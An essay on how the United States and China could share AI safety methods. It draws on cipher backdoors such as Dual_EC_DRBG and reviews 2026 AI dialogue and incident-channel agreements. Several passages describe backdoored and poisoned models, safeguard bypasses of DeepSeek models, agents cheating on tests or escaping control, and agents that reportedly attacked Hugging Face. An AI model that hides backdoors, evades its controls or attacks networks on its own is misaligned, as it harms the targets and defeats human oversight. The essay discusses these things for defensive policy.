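In 2003 the NSA approved AES for American top-secret information, so the United States was relying on the cipher it recommended to everyone else. The best published attack on the version with the shortest key is only about four times faster than trying every key, and would take almost three trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

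A foreign government can adopt AES without trusting the United States, because its own engineers can read the design, try to break it and write their own version. China still uses its national cipher, SM4, for much official work, but Chinese companies also build AES into their products.

Publishing a design is not enough if part of it has no explanation. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output, and *P* by *s* to produce the next secret number. Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply the output by *d*:

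*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the next secret number, which determines everything the generator will produce afterwards. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Outsiders cannot calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but the person who chose the points could have picked *d* first.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden, and suspicion fell mainly on this generator. NIST advised people to stop using it and then withdrew it.

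The episode also hurt the United States. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment that used the generator, disclosed that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with their own. In 2018 an ISO committee declined to add two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, to its general list, although nobody had found a backdoor in either, partly because delegates no longer trusted the agency.

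Secret standards are even worse. Police and armed forces in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard whose designers kept its ciphers secret. In 2023 Dutch researchers who had extracted the ciphers showed that one of them cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, which an attacker with ordinary equipment can try in about a minute.

For AI methods, these cases favour sharing instructions over finished models. A rival's engineers can read training code and test cases line by line, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. A finished detector for unfamiliar images therefore carries the same risk as a generator with an unexplained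 *Q*, so the recipient should train its own.

Training data can carry a backdoor too. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes. A cautious recipient would use the published training method with its own data.

The two countries could also hold an open contest for AI safeguards, like the one that chose the AES encryption standard, with engineers from each country attacking the other's entries. The result would probably be less clear, because a cipher's task is precisely defined and several AES candidates survived years of attack, whereas determined attackers have broken most published defences for language models. But if every entry failed, both armies would at least know not to rely on them.

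### Writing papers together

Co-authors can tell each other why an experiment failed, which published papers rarely explain. American and Chinese researchers often write papers together. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of their joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, to about two and a half times the number that British and Chinese researchers wrote together, but grew only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. The magazine *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. In 2024 there were 134 out of 4,497, so the share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%.

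Those figures cover all AI research. In safety research, as Bucknall and colleagues found, China is the most frequent foreign partner of American authors.

American export controls exempt fundamental research, meaning work that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A Chinese student in an American laboratory can therefore take part in it freely. But showing the student controlled technology that the laboratory intends to keep secret counts as an export to China, even inside the United States. The United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, but the American side limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI.

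Fear can keep scientists from doing research that the law permits. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the arrest of several academics whose cases later collapsed. In a survey of 1,304 American scientists of Chinese descent by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

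Academic work also tends to stay in universities. Professors can show how to make an image classifier more robust, but the people who decide whether a Chinese drone needs such a classifier may never read their paper. Several of the Chinese universities closest to the army are on the US Entity List, so American researchers have the most reason to avoid the people who could pass the method on to the army.

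### Joint testing by government institutes

In November 2024 American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test of their new international network, using a published model from the American company Meta. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. China does not belong to the network, but its institutes could do something similar with the Americans:

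1. Both sides choose a published model and a public test suite on a harmless subject.
2. Each runs the tests on its own computers.
3. They exchange scores and settings.
4. They look for the cause of any large difference.
5. Each uses the improved procedure on its own models in private.

If the suite has 1,000 questions and the model fails about 10% of them, two runs will rarely differ by more than three percentage points by chance. A gap of eight points would mean that the institutes are testing differently, perhaps because one gives the model more time. Finding the reason would teach both institutes something they would not have learned from each other's published manuals, and neither would have to reveal a secret model.

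So far only the American side has tested its rival's models. In 2025 the American government's AI testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using their published weights. It reported that when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The result was useful to DeepSeek's engineers, but the American government had published it as a warning to customers, so the engineers had good reason to read it as advertising.

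Chinese testers cannot examine the leading American models in the same way because the models' developers keep the weights secret. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services since September 2025. In June 2026 the American government briefly stopped all foreign citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, according to *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal.

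Chinese law could also restrict joint testing. A 2021 rule bars anyone who finds a security flaw in a network product from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If regulators apply the rule to AI models, a Chinese institute that finds a dangerous flaw in an American model could tell the company that made it but not an American institute. Joint testers would need an exemption or could discuss only flaws that are already public.

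### Exchanges between laboratories

Engineers who have contained a runaway agent, or noticed a model cheating on its tests, have practical knowledge that is hard to convey in a paper. Regular visits are the best way to pass it on, as they were for American and Russian weapons engineers. In a small start, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss AI risks, according to a January 2024 report in the *Financial Times*.

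American law is strictest about direct help. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, helping foreigners to develop or use a weapon is a defence service that needs the State Department's permission, and the department's policy is to refuse it for China. The rule can apply even if the helper uses only public information. An American engineer may therefore publish a guide to testing target-recognition software, but could break the law by teaching Chinese army engineers how to follow it.

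Chinese engineers face their own risks. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data that bear on national security. That wording is broad enough to worry anyone who discusses an unreleased model with foreigners. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

The weapons laboratories worked for their governments, but the leading AI laboratories are companies that compete for the same customers. A government can permit an exchange between them but cannot easily make their engineers speak freely. World Journal reports that American officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on the models' answers. A company that believes this will suspect that a visitor who asks about safety has another motive.

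### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides announced no joint result and never held a second round under President Biden. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

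The Trump administration took up the subject again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries could discuss AI because the United States was ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he wanted to write American best practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". This sounded more like a plan to spread American rules than to share safety methods with China.

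On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session of an AI dialogue during the same round of talks, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the alert channel at the White House a few days later.

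Each government published its own text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese text, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
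| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next session | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Alert channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the two texts probably mean the same thing. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference in wording could matter if an official must quickly decide whether a fault in a drone's simple target-recognition program is a "super intelligence" incident.

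In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government had come to offering a safety method, but it was only an expectation, and he named no method, institute or date.

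Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

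That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is much less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included it. Bessent described it once as covering any military decision and once as covering only major actions. A drone that picks its own target in a small clash would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

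Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a Russian state media report. Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement on human control, and these talks would be an obvious place to ask it to join.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a spoken understanding about military AI, but no published procedure for the alert channel and no shared testing method. The two governments set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN).

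### Obstacles to using the channel

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it meant a stolen model, a computer break-in or a market crash. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was clearer, requiring each to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A similar definition for AI could cover any system that acts against the other country's networks or forces without a decision by its own government.

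Bessent's examples of what the two sides should discuss include runaway agents and groups outside any government's control, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But a week before the Shenzhen meeting ended, neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and they still had not done so by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

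A government can only pass on warnings it has received. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. The reports also go to the state government rather than the federal government.

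The developer may also be unaware that its own agents carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the target had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government could have spent a week investigating an American attack before US officials had a reason to call.

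The officials in charge are also an odd match for the task. The dialogue is part of the trade talks and is led by a finance minister and a vice premier responsible for the economy. They meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but they do not run AI testing institutes or command armed forces. A quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their work on AI, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

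Bessent's department, the Treasury, has a further conflict because it will discuss safety with Chinese officials after helping to limit their country's computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

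China's testing bodies are not close counterparts to the American ones. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions, is a network of universities, laboratories and government-linked institutes. The United States added one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to its Entity List in March 2025. American testers could discuss published work with the academy but would need legal advice before sharing anything else.

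Espionage could end the talks, as the Cox report ended those between the nuclear laboratories. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Bessent said the case did not come up in discussions with the Chinese, and analysts quoted by The Straits Times did not expect it to stop the dialogue. A warning channel between officials can probably survive such a scandal, but visits between AI laboratories would be much more vulnerable because every visitor would look like a possible spy.

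### What China could offer

In his May remarks, Bessent assumed that China would learn good practice from the United States. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed instead that the two countries "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Russian officials had likewise wanted both sides to gain from the warhead exchange.

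China has more experience with compulsory testing before release than the United States. Under a 2024 technical document from its standards committee, a company offering a chatbot to the public needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should. Much of this testing concerns political content, and Americans have no wish to copy that part. But Chinese regulators have put hundreds of services through the tests and must know a lot about how companies prepare for them and whether the results hold up afterwards.

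China also requires faster reporting. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules concern damage to networks rather than faults in AI models, but American officials could learn from China whether such short deadlines produce useful warnings or mostly guesses.

The most valuable thing China could share is an honest account of its AI failures, which Americans cannot get from published model weights. Reports on how a Chinese agent escaped its controls, or why a self-driving vehicle misread a road, would show American engineers which faults both countries' systems share. Chinese officials might reasonably ask for American reports in return.

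The American government protects its secrets with a Belgian cipher, which it chose through the AES contest after the design had withstood public attempts to break it. American officials may doubt that a rival's safety ideas are worth having, but they could put a Chinese test or safeguard through the same kind of public testing and adopt it if it passed. Chinese engineers would also have more reason to use a standard that they had helped to write.

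### Warning a rival and preventing the accident

An incident channel warns a rival that something has already gone wrong, so that the rival does not mistake an accident for an attack and perhaps has time to protect itself. Sharing a safety method, such as a better detector or a stronger limit on an agent's network access, makes the accident itself less likely. The alert channel agreed in September provides only warnings, while the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would begin to make accidents less likely.

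Suppose four serious AI accidents a year in one country affect its rival, and each has a one-in-200 chance of starting a military clash. The yearly risk of a clash is then about 2%. If a warning halves the chance of a clash but arrives in time for only half of the accidents, the risk falls to 1.5%. If safety methods instead prevent half of the accidents, it falls to 1%. Using both warnings and safety methods reduces it to 0.75%.

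Warnings are easier to share than safety methods because they reveal no technology and improve nobody's weapons. They are also easier to fake. A government that had attacked deliberately could call and blame a runaway agent, so the rival will want evidence, such as the agent's activity records and proof that it has been shut down. The rival must also answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

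A warning about an accident can also pass on a safety method if an explanation follows. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese network because the filter meant to contain them failed. In the first call, the Americans need only say that the agents are American, that nobody ordered the attack, and how to block them. A month later, the company could publish a report on how the filter failed and how the company fixed it. Chinese engineers with a similar filter would then know what to check, and because the report would be public, American export rules would generally not restrict it.
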